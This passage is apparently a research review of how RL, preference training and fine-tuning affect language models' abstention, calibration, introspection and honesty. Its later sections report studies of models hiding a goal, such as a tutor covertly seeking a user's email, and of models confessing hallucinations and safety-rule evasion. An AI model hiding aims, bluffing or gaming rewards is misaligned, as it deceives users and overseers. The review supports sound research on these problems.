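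Later training could teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may give partial credit. A model with a 95% chance of being right on 60% of the questions and a 5% chance on the rest would get 59% right by answering everything, but 57% by abstaining on the hard questions. If each wrong answer lost a point, it would score 18 per 100 questions by answering everything and 54 by abstaining on the hard ones.

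They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question's instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. This penalty is the threshold formula solved for $c$. For a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, which doesn't fit its formula). Since the target is in the prompt, the same model can be cautious about a medical question and still offer its best guess in a pub quiz.

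### Three scores instead of two

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of changing only the reward. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then evaluated them on CRAG and three other question sets. One version of RL gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know", so its threshold was zero. The other gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so its threshold was 50%. They also tried ordinary SFT and a form of R-Tuning, the relabelling method from the previous section.

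The table shows Llama's average results over the four sets when it had to answer from memory. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of its attempted answers that were right.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| SFT on true answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| SFT with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
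| RL, two scores | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| RL, three scores | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

Both RL runs used the same algorithm on the model's own answers, but the run with the three-valued reward more than tripled abstention, while the other eliminated it. Training on relabelled data made the model abstain almost as often as the three-valued reward did, but on the wrong questions, and its remaining answers were no more reliable than before training. Relabelling worked better on Qwen, where it raised the share of attempted answers that were right from 27% to 46%, compared with 59% for the three-valued reward.

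The comparison is a little unfair to relabelling. Wei and colleagues labelled a question unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, whereas the three-valued reward makes abstaining worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. Their main measure, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, is also the reward they trained on, so the two shares are more informative when reported separately.

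In another test, the model had documents from a search to work with, and Wei and colleagues varied the score for abstaining. This moves the threshold:

| Score for "I don't know" | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% removed 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones. About 63% of the dropped answers would therefore have been right, as we should expect if the model dropped those with a 50% to 75% chance of being right. Between the lower two thresholds, only 13% of the dropped answers would have been right, so the model trained at the 25% threshold was apparently still guessing on questions it should have declined to answer. These figures are rough because they compare separate training runs.

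The checker has to recognise right answers. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged the answers with simple rules, the trained model abstained on nearly everything. It gave wrong answers to 3.6% of questions and right answers to almost none. The rules presumably reject right answers that are worded unexpectedly, so the model's chance of earning the reward falls below the threshold even on questions it can answer.

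Other comparisons help show whether the samples have to be fresh. With the search documents, the untrained Llama model answered 54.1% of questions wrongly on average over the four sets. DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs reduced this only to 51.1%. Collecting new pairs after each round lowered it to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth. RL with three scores lowered it to 18.8%. DPO also uses a different loss than RL, so fresh samples may not account for the whole difference.

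Fine-tuning on the model's own reasoning helped little. Wei and colleagues trained Llama on samples that ended in the right answer, or in "I don't know" for questions labelled unknown. It still gave wrong answers from memory to 56.8% of questions. Adding the same labels to the three-valued reward slightly lowered the average result in the search setting. Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels had gone out of date during training.

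### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also give an answer and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with a method called RLCR. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$z - (q - z)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts of rain. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is

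$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$, so a model earns the most by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, a model that states 60% earns 0.36 on average, while one that states 100% earns 0.20.

When the model's stated confidence equals its true chance of being right, $p$, its total expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone would not ensure this, because a model could avoid it by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another common measure that rewards honesty, would also fail because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would then earn a higher expected reward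 than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 questions, each with a set of paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, and the rest were missing one or both. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They also tested the models on six other sets of factual, mathematical, scientific and common-sense questions.

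| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RL, right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After ordinary RL, the model's results were what we would expect if it always stated complete certainty. Its accuracy of 63% and its calibration error of 0.37 add up to 1, as do the two figures for each of the other sets. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But on the training task, the tokens of a right answer had a higher average probability than those of a wrong one in 72% of pairs. The token probabilities therefore held some information about which answers were doubtful that the model's stated confidence did not.

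RLCR's model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving its confidence as a number, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. RLCR without the analysis still achieved a calibration error of 0.09, whereas asking the ordinary RL model to write one reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A supervised alternative came close to RLCR's calibration. Damani and colleagues collected the ordinary RL model's answers, marked them right or wrong, and fine-tuned a second model to predict the marks. Its calibration error was 0.07 on the training task and 0.24 on the others. Confidence estimates therefore don't have to come from RL, although they do depend on the answers of the model being assessed. Running a second large model takes more compute, and on unfamiliar sets the second model ranked right answers above wrong ones less reliably than RLCR did (58% of pairs,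 against 68%).

RLCR's calibration error of 0.21 on other sets is still high, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports a method that needs no reference answers because it derives the reward from the model's own token probabilities. The method improved calibration in mathematics and multiple-choice tests without lowering accuracy.

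### How ordinary RL removes refusals

RL for mathematics usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this reward affects refusals. They trained four Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, then gave them unanswerable questions. Some were competition problems in which a language model had removed a necessary fact or made it vague. Others were school word problems and factual questions such as where all aliens are located. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know.

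Every model refused less often after RL. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before RL and 8% afterwards. Across the four models and three sets, the refusal rate after RL was usually 1% or less, and never above 16%. The threshold predicts this, since every training problem had an answer and refusals were never rewarded.

When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those, the Qwen 2.5 7B base model refused 81% of the word problems and 94% of the factual questions. The smallest model barely changed until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy mostly fell by 0 to 5 points, but on a set of 40 competition problems three of the four models lost 7 to 10 points.

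Studies disagree about whether RL makes reasoning models hallucinate more. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared models with and without reasoning training and found much higher hallucination rates in the reasoning models on three benchmarks. However, several of these had only been trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model, without RL, so the comparison mixes on-policy and off-policy training. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) separates the two and reports that fine-tuning followed by RL generally reduced hallucination, while imitation alone and RL without fine-tuning first both increased it. A survey from January 2026, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, treats the dispute as open but describes the loss of abstention under RL as systematic.

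Concern about calibration after RL goes back at least to GPT-4. Histograms in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after RL. Its average score on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams hardly changed, from 73.7% before to 74.0% after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward reflects people's preferences between answers.

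Such damage can be superficial. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes an RLHF model that also looked badly calibrated until the researchers made its probabilities less extreme by dividing their logarithms by 2.5 and rescaling. With two options, this turns 99% into 86%. Dividing by the same number largely fixed calibration on several tasks, so the model's probabilities were too extreme but still informative. According to the paper, heavier RL might do harm that this adjustment can't repair.

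*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026) reports that models are still overconfident and attributes this to tests that neglect calibration and to the chat format. It cites Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Tsui found a similar asymmetry in how models correct errors. Some of the overconfidence may therefore come from the role in which an answer appears rather than from RL.

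### Does the model track its knowledge or the look of the question?

A model could learn to refuse certain kinds of question without any sense of what it knows. Shi and colleagues found that models trained only on mathematics refused more factual questions, and took this as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Their reward trains a model to spot faulty questions, but it doesn't directly train it to recognise what it doesn't know. On a problem that has an answer, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is still the better choice however hard the problem is. Their factual test also contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%.

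Wei and colleagues' models provide a better test, because they were trained on factual questions and then given 1,319 school mathematics problems, of which the original Llama model solved 83.0%. The model trained on relabelled data answered "I don't know" to 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right. The model trained by RL with three scores abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right. Relabelling had taught the model to abstain even on problems it could solve before. RL had not, although it had made the model abstain on about half of the factual questions it was given without documents.

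*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested both easy and obscure factual questions. The reward for short answers was 1 if right, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 if wrong, so answering earned more on average than refusing only when the chance of being right was above 10%. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered nearly every question in TriviaQA, a general trivia set, and was right about a third of the time. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, it answered 73% of the questions and was right on about 4% of those.

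| Qwen3-4B | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 33.7% | 65.9% | 2.7% | 70.6% |
| After RL | 45.4% | 28.9% | 1.8% | 13.0% |

After training, the model still answered about three quarters of the trivia questions but only 15% of the obscure ones in SimpleQA. That fits the 10% threshold, since its chance of being right was usually well above 10% on the trivia questions and below it on SimpleQA. But the training data included trivia questions from the same source, so the model might have refused SimpleQA questions more often because they looked unfamiliar. Refusing also seems to be much easier to learn than the facts themselves. In a second model, wrong answers to trivia questions fell quickly at the start of training, and accuracy began to rise only after they had levelled off.

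A stricter test would use questions that look alike and vary only what the model knows. After RL, an experimenter could invent a thousand people, teach the model the birthplaces of a randomly chosen half, and ask about all of them. If the model relied on how a question looks, it would abstain equally often on both halves. If its abstention depended on what it had learned, it would answer for the people it was taught about and say "I don't know" for the rest.

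## Does training on its own outputs give a model knowledge of its internal states?

Declining to answer is weak evidence of introspection, because a model can learn which kinds of question to decline without using information about its internal states. Researchers therefore test for introspection with questions that can't be answered from their text alone, such as how the model would respond to a different question. They also change the model's activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer, and ask it whether it detects a change.

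### Why imitation might discourage introspection

*Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs*, a forum note by the pseudonymous GradientDissenter, explains why on-policy training might matter for introspection. Text about inner states describes whoever wrote it. When a diarist writes that her mind has gone blank, or an older chatbot writes that it has no feelings, teacher forcing rewards the model for predicting the sentence, regardless of its own activations. Using those activations to describe itself wouldn't improve the prediction. GradientDissenter worries that even a model capable of introspection might learn never to introspect when asked about its internal states.

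RL can change this incentive because the reward depends on the result. Suppose a reasoning model is given a question it can't answer, and some internal signal of its ignorance leads it to write "I don't know this" in its working. If the final answer then scores better than a guess would have, the update makes the whole sequence more likely. This doesn't require anyone to supply a correct description of the model's state, but it does require a reward that favours admitting ignorance over guessing, which a plain right-or-wrong score never does.

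GradientDissenter offers this as a hypothesis, with several doubts. Models might answer questions about themselves correctly because developers deliberately train them to, and that training might generalise. RL might produce only a shallow skill, such as noticing a missing answer, without any wider ability to examine what the model knows. Fine-tuning could in principle reward introspection too, if reasoning that draws on the model's internal state improves its final answers enough.

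The note's main example is also open to dispute. Models usually give the wrong number when asked how many tokens a sentence contains, although GradientDissenter thinks they probably have that information. A reader replied that little in training would reward an exact count, so the model may not have one to report. Another comment was that people are unaware of the blind spot in their own vision.

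If the argument is right, what matters is whether the correct report varies with the model's own state. RL is one way to ensure this, but a developer can also measure something about the model, write a report that matches the measurement and train the model to imitate it. Most of the experiments below use the second method.

### Models that predict their own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, without writing out any working. A typical question was whether the model would continue the sequence "1, 4, 6" with an even or an odd number. The researchers then gave the model the sequence and checked its prediction.

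Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models on 30,000 examples in which the target was a fact about the model's own behaviour. Before this training, the models did about as well as if they had always given the most common answer. On question sets outside the training data, GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

That improvement alone doesn't require introspection, since a model could learn facts about itself from examples, as it learns other facts. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a second model on the same kind and number of facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did after this matched training, even though GPT-4o was generally the more capable model.

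In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with further fine-tuning that included no facts about the new behaviour, and the model's predictions about itself shifted accordingly. They suggest that the model works out internally what it would answer and then reports a property of that answer, which they call self-simulation. But the model failed when it had to predict something about a long output, such as a story, and the training didn't carry over to related tasks such as coordinating with copies of itself.

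These models are several generations old, but the design is still useful because it separates two things that on-policy training combines. The facts came from the model's own outputs, but the training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers.

### Explanations that follow a changed model

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that a model's reports about itself can keep up as training changes it, even though fixed labels about the model should go out of date, as the "I don't know" labels discussed earlier can.

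Guo and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-8B. In one task, they gave the model a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A" and asked how its answer would change without the hint. If the original model chose A with the hint and B without it, the target explanation was that the answer would change to B. They trained the model on these explanations and added a penalty for changing its ordinary answers. Some answers changed anyway, so some of the target explanations became false.

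After training, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour better than they matched the labels. Where the behaviour and the labels conflicted, the explanations matched the behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in a task about judging people in Reddit stories and 63% in one about refusing requests. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted further, and its explanations matched the old labels better than they matched its new behaviour.

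Another test added nonsense questions in the same format, with made-up answers. The model learned to answer them but received no explanations of those answers. It still correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint on 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had trained on, and on 79.8% of new ones. A version without the nonsense training explained this model's behaviour on those questions only at chance level.

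Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one prompt to another. When this shifted the model's answer, it shifted the explanation in the same direction. The correlation between the two shifts was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. The explanation therefore seems to reuse much of the computation that produces the answer. They do not claim that this amounts to awareness or complete access to the model's internal workings.

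The labels could also describe a different model. Guo and colleagues replaced Qwen's labels with ones describing Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases. The trained model's explanations matched its behaviour less often, 69% of the time instead of 88%, but they still described it better than either set of labels did.

This result is in tension with another of their experiments. When they added random errors to labels that they refreshed at every step, the effect persisted when 70% of the labels were correct but disappeared at 60%. Another model's labels may do less harm than random errors because they are consistent. Guo and colleagues also report that varying the learning rate produced evidence that agreement between labels and behaviour is not the whole explanation. Still, a model can learn to describe its present behaviour from text about its past behaviour, or even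 about another model's.

### Detecting a concept added to the activations

Predicting an answer could involve nothing more than starting to compute it. A test that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced in 2025, and describes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), changes the internal state without changing the text:

1. Record the model's activations at one layer while it reads a request such as "Tell me about bread".
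2. Subtract the average activations for a set of unrelated words. The difference is a list of numbers, called a steering vector, that stands for bread.
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in half of the trials.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. In half of the trials, add a multiple of the steering vector to its activations.

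The text is the same with and without an injection, so the model can't find the answer by reading it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials with an injection, and almost never claimed to detect one when nothing had been injected.

It is less surprising that the model can name the concept, since adding activations for bread makes it more likely to write "bread". To detect the addition, the model must respond to something being unusual. Lindsey suggests that it may have a mechanism that reacts when activations differ from what is normal for the context. In his view, the most mundane explanation of his results is that several separate circuits each support one narrow ability.

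An injection might also push the model towards saying "yes" whatever the question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) tested this by asking a model with altered activations questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. In Llama 3.1 8B, the injection raised the score for "yes" by almost exactly the same amount on these questions as on the question about injected thoughts, so a "yes" from this model was not evidence that it had detected the injection. Lindsey had run a similar check on the two Claude models and found no such increase.

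### Which stage of training produced the ability?

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in training at which a model begins to detect injected thoughts. They used OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage of training. Their main measure was the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is zero if the model reports an injected thought equally often with and without an injection.

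The pretrained model and the model after SFT both gave many false alarms and couldn't distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. After DPO, the next stage, the model gave almost no false alarms and detected some of the injections. This ability appeared before RL, so RL wasn't needed to produce it.

To find out what in DPO made the difference, Macar and colleagues took the SFT model and trained it on 5,000 preference pairs in several ways. Write $y^+$ for the preferred answer to a prompt $x$ and $y^-$ for the rejected one. In its simplest form, the loss is

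$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. Standard DPO also subtracts the same difference as computed by a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model.

| Model | Detection minus false alarms, in points | Injected concept detected and named |
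|---|---|---|
| OLMo's own SFT stage | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| OLMo's own DPO stage | +9.8 | 3.5% |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| DPO with shuffled labels | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| DPO with reversed labels | −21.8 | 1.0% |

(The last five rows start from the SFT stage.)

SFT on the preferred answers left the model unable to discriminate. A shuffled version of the preference training used the same answers and loss but chose the preferred answer in each pair at random, and it scored about zero. So the model needed training that contrasted the two answers and correctly marked which was preferred. A different loss that also contrasts the two answers gave +14.3.

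The topic mattered much less. Leaving out any one subject area still gave between +8.3 and +14.2, and training on mathematics alone gave +7.8, so the model evidently didn't learn detection by copying statements about thoughts.

Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The share of injections that the model both detected and named was 4.6% after SFT on the preferred answers and only 7.0% after standard DPO. The negative scores may be partly due to the scoring method, because the judge counted incoherent replies as failures to detect. If a model says "yes" indiscriminately and injections garble some of its replies, it will seem to detect a thought less often when there is one than when there isn't.

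The effect also depended on $\beta$, which was 0.1 for the result in the table. With $\beta = 0.5$, the result was −0.3. DPO on the pretrained Gemma 3 27B gave +4.6 at best, far below the +38.2 of Google's finished model. Macar and colleagues think Gemma's full training includes stages or data that they couldn't reproduce, and they haven't identified how training creates the ability.

### A default answer of "no"

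Macar and colleagues traced how the finished Gemma model detects an injection. Certain features, or recurring patterns in its activations, push it towards answering "no" unless something suppresses them. An injection activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which together suppress the "no" features. When the experimenters restored the "no" features to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the pretrained model, the main "no" feature responded much less clearly to injections.

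A simple push towards "yes" can't explain all of Gemma's detections. If moving the activations in one direction just made "yes" more likely, moving them in the opposite direction should make it less likely. But for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, moving the activations along the difference between the two vectors triggered detection, and so did moving them in the exact opposite direction.

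Another experiment supports the worry that training a model to imitate text discourages it from making such reports. Chat models learn to deny having thoughts or feelings, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this made them less likely to report detecting an injection. They removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests. With a weaker injection than before, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

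Preference training also improved detection in all five models tested. It used about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer affirmed some functional counterpart of inner states and the rejected answer denied it. SFT on the same material didn't reproduce this improvement and often made models claim to detect thoughts indiscriminately. So denials learned in training can hide an ability that imitating affirmations doesn't uncover. GPT-4.1-mini generated the pairs, so even the successful training used another model's text.

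### Who wrote OLMo's preference pairs?

Macar and colleagues drew their 5,000 preference pairs from the public dataset that OLMo's developers made for its instruction-following version. If OLMo had written the pairs itself, its DPO results might be evidence for on-policy training.

According to the developers' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the preferred answers in one part of that dataset come from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The pairs for longer conversations come from GPT or Qwen models. In another part, a GPT model judged answers from a varied pool of models. Whichever models were in that pool, the pairs formed a fixed collection, and OLMo wrote no new answers during DPO.

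The results therefore support contrastive training, which compares a better answer with a worse one, rather than on-policy data. *Olmo 3* reports a similar result for reasoning. Further supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's reasoning made Olmo worse, but training it to prefer that reasoning to a weaker model's made it better. The developers think this is because the difference between the two answers matters more than the quality of either.

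Pairs written by OLMo itself might still have worked better. All the training conditions in the table used the same fixed pairs, so we can't tell from these results whether OLMo's own pairs would have helped. A fair test would keep the quality gap between the two answers the same and change only who wrote them.

### Training on altered internal states

Preference training produced the ability to detect injected concepts as a side effect. Macar and colleagues also trained Gemma to do this directly, using supervised learning on its own altered activations. The target response was "Yes, I detect an injected thought" with the name of the concept, or "No" when there was no injection. They trained only one vector, which they added to Gemma's activations, and left the rest of the model unchanged. On 100 new concepts, the detection rate rose by 74.7 percentage points with no false alarms. Because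 such a small change had such a large effect, they conclude that the training mostly brought out an ability the model already had.

Hahami and colleagues used a task in which saying "yes" more often doesn't help. The model read ten numbered sentences while a steering vector altered its activations at one of them, and it had to identify that sentence by number. They trained the model with the ordinary next-token loss on the correct number. The sentences and the form of the answer were fixed, but the right answer depended on what had happened inside the model.

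| Model | Correct sentence before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The accuracies are averages over many layers and injection strengths, and at the best setting the trained models were always right. The two larger models had also reached 100% at their best settings before training, so training mainly widened the range of injections they could locate. Training with random vectors instead of concepts raised the smallest model's accuracy only to 14.9%.

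It is less clear that the training taught general introspection. Hahami and colleagues also tested the models on a task they weren't trained for, which was to say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The smallest model improved from 30.2% to 52.2%, and the researchers present this as a transfer of the skill. But guessing gives 50%, and so does always naming the same sentence, because the experiment swaps the two strengths halfway through each trial. The trained model scored 100% at the best setting tested, so it could compare some injections, but on average it did little better than chance.

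Locating an injection may also be easy for reasons that have little to do with introspection. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports up to 88% accuracy on the same task, without special training, when the injection came at an early layer. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) points out that an injection may leave an easily decoded trace, which a model could use without any general ability to inspect its own computation. To check for such traces, the researchers train a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's activations.

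Researchers also disagree about what should count as introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) cites an objection by Singh and colleagues that models may only be detecting anomalies in general, without a separate process that represents their own states. It replies that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection, if the report depends on the internal change and the change doesn't translate directly into the answer. On either view, imitation can teach a model to report an altered state if the training labels depend on that state. This counts against any claim that only RL can teach this, though an injected vector is much simpler to report than a belief or a motive.

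### Learning to admit mistakes

Self-report fine-tuning has a more practical aim, which is to train a model to say truthfully whether its previous answer was a lie. In the training conversations, the assistant gives a wrong answer half of the time, and the user then asks whether the answer was a lie. Earlier work by Li and colleagues found that this training also made models more willing to reveal hidden goals, but less accurate on factual questions.

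Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) tried to avoid that damage by using the model's own mistakes. They asked GPT-4.1 each of a large set of questions ten times and kept those it got right in 40% to 80% of attempts. They then made two versions of the training data, one with wrong answers the model had given and one with wrong answers it had never chosen. Both versions had the same questions and format, and both were used for SFT, so "on-policy" here describes only the source of the wrong answers.

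| | Trained on its own errors | Trained on foreign errors |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting errors despite an instruction to hide them (confessions after wrong answers minus those after right ones) | 5 points | 48 points |
| Wrong answers to factual questions that the original model had got right | 11% | 48% |

Honesty generalized much further after training on foreign errors. In another test, the model played a tutor with a hidden aim, such as obtaining the user's email address. The version trained on foreign errors admitted the aim almost every time someone asked directly, while the version trained on its own errors did so much less often. But foreign errors also caused most of the loss in factual accuracy, which training on the model's own errors largely avoided. Chaurasia and colleagues call the outcome a negative result, because switching to the model's own errors removed this side effect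 along with much of the gain in honesty.

According to Chaurasia and colleagues, the method works only if the model also trains on giving the wrong answers. The problem therefore can't be fixed by leaving those answers out of the loss, as Wu and colleagues did with planted errors.

Tests did not support two possible explanations for the difference in honesty. The first was that a model learns less from confessing to errors it believes. If so, training on wrong answers it rarely gives should work better than training on its most common ones, but answers it had given 13% of the time worked no better than answers it had given 65% of the time. The second was that the model trained on its own errors had simply learned to reject whatever it would have said. However, it rejected 89% of foreign wrong answers, the same share as the other version, and it rejected more of its own wrong answers, 47%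 against 27%.

That last figure is evidence that training on the model's own errors works better for the narrower task of recognising them. But the test contained no right answers, so the model may only have become more willing to say it was wrong.

Chaurasia and colleagues suggest that a habit of reporting in line with the model's beliefs carries over. GPT-4.1 can probably recognise an answer it never gives as false, so admitting the lie is consistent with its knowledge. When it is trained to confess to an error it might make sincerely, the label comes from an answer key, which resembles the mismatch in fine-tuning on unknown facts. This explanation remains a guess because GPT-4.1's activations aren't public.

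The experiment used one model and mostly one random seed. The post gives two error rates for the original model on the factual questions, "essentially 0%" in its introduction and 9% in its results. The researchers chose questions the model had already answered correctly, so the 0% may reflect that selection and the 9% a repeat test. Training the model on its own errors therefore raised its error rate by either 11 points or only 2. Training on foreign errors raised it far more, whichever baseline is used.

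### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI has used RL to train GPT-5 Thinking to assess responses it has just written, in reports called confessions. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, published by DeepLearning.AI, describes this work by Joglekar, Chen and colleagues. In part of the training, the model earned the usual reward for a good response. In the rest, it wrote a response and then, when asked, a confession. The confession listed the instructions and goals the response should have met, how well the response had met them, and anything ambiguous about them. A reward model scored the confession for completeness and accuracy, so admitting a fault could earn a reward.

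The researchers ran 12 evaluations, which covered hallucination, following instructions, resisting attempts to get around safety rules, and an impossible coding task. In 11 of them, the trained model confessed at least half of the times it misbehaved. Across the five evaluations for hallucination, the results were:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

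The model therefore confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed in about 21% of the cases where it hadn't hallucinated. (The four published shares add up to only 95.3%, so these rates are approximate.)

This is the closest of these experiments to the RL half of GradientDissenter's hypothesis, because the reward depends on whether the report about the model's latest answer is true. But the result doesn't show that the model consults its internal states. Another model could find many broken instructions by reading the response, and the model might confess to hallucinating because it knows which kinds of question usually lead to wrong answers. Binder and colleagues' comparison would help test this, by training a second model on the same confessions and then having it try to write confessions for GPT-5's new answers.

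The OpenAI researchers also acknowledge that a model won't confess to something it doesn't know is wrong.

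## What are the costs and limits of training on a model's own samples?

On-policy training can reward a response, such as a confession, a corrected calculation or an "I don't know", only after the model has written it. The training therefore needs a steady supply of new text from the model, and some of that text has to be worth reinforcing.

### The price of fresh text

Developers can reuse a fixed set of reference answers for several passes and several models, but rollouts go out of date as the model changes. On-policy training therefore needs new rollouts at every step, and the model writes them one token at a time. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a student with 7 billion parameters, writing the rollouts and scoring them with the teacher took 76% of the time in each training step. A run of 200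 steps used 12,800 rollouts of up to 16,384 tokens each and took five and a half to six hours on eight processors.

Whether it is worth training on the student's own samples depends partly on the loss. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports distillation experiments that varied the source of the text separately from the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. Forward KL gave good results whatever the source, whereas reverse KL worked better on the student's own text. On-policy text also helped with harder versions of Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, under both KL directions, but this advantage did not reliably persist after a later round of RL.

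### One success in 10,000 attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one right answer in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. The table shows how many attempts it takes to get a right answer.

| Chance of at least one right answer | Attempts if 1 in 100 succeeds | Attempts if 1 in 10,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 | about 6,900 |
| 95% | 299 | about 30,000 |
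| 99% | 459 | about 46,000 |

If Yu and colleagues had used their entire run on one problem with a success rate of 1 in 10,000, they could have expected one or two right answers. With answers sampled in groups of eight, only about one group in 1,250 would contain a right answer, and the model would learn nothing from the rest.

The slope that RL follows is also nearly zero at such low success rates. In the simplest case, a single parameter sets the log-odds of success, and the slope of the expected score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. The slope is 0.25 for a problem the model solves half the time, but about 0.0001, or 2,500 times smaller, for one it solves once in 10,000 attempts.

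This limit can shift during training, because practice on one problem changes how the model answers others. Suppose a solution needs four independent steps, and the model gets each right one time in ten. It will solve the problem once in 10,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to one in two, it will solve the problem once in 16 attempts.

### Does RL go beyond the base model?

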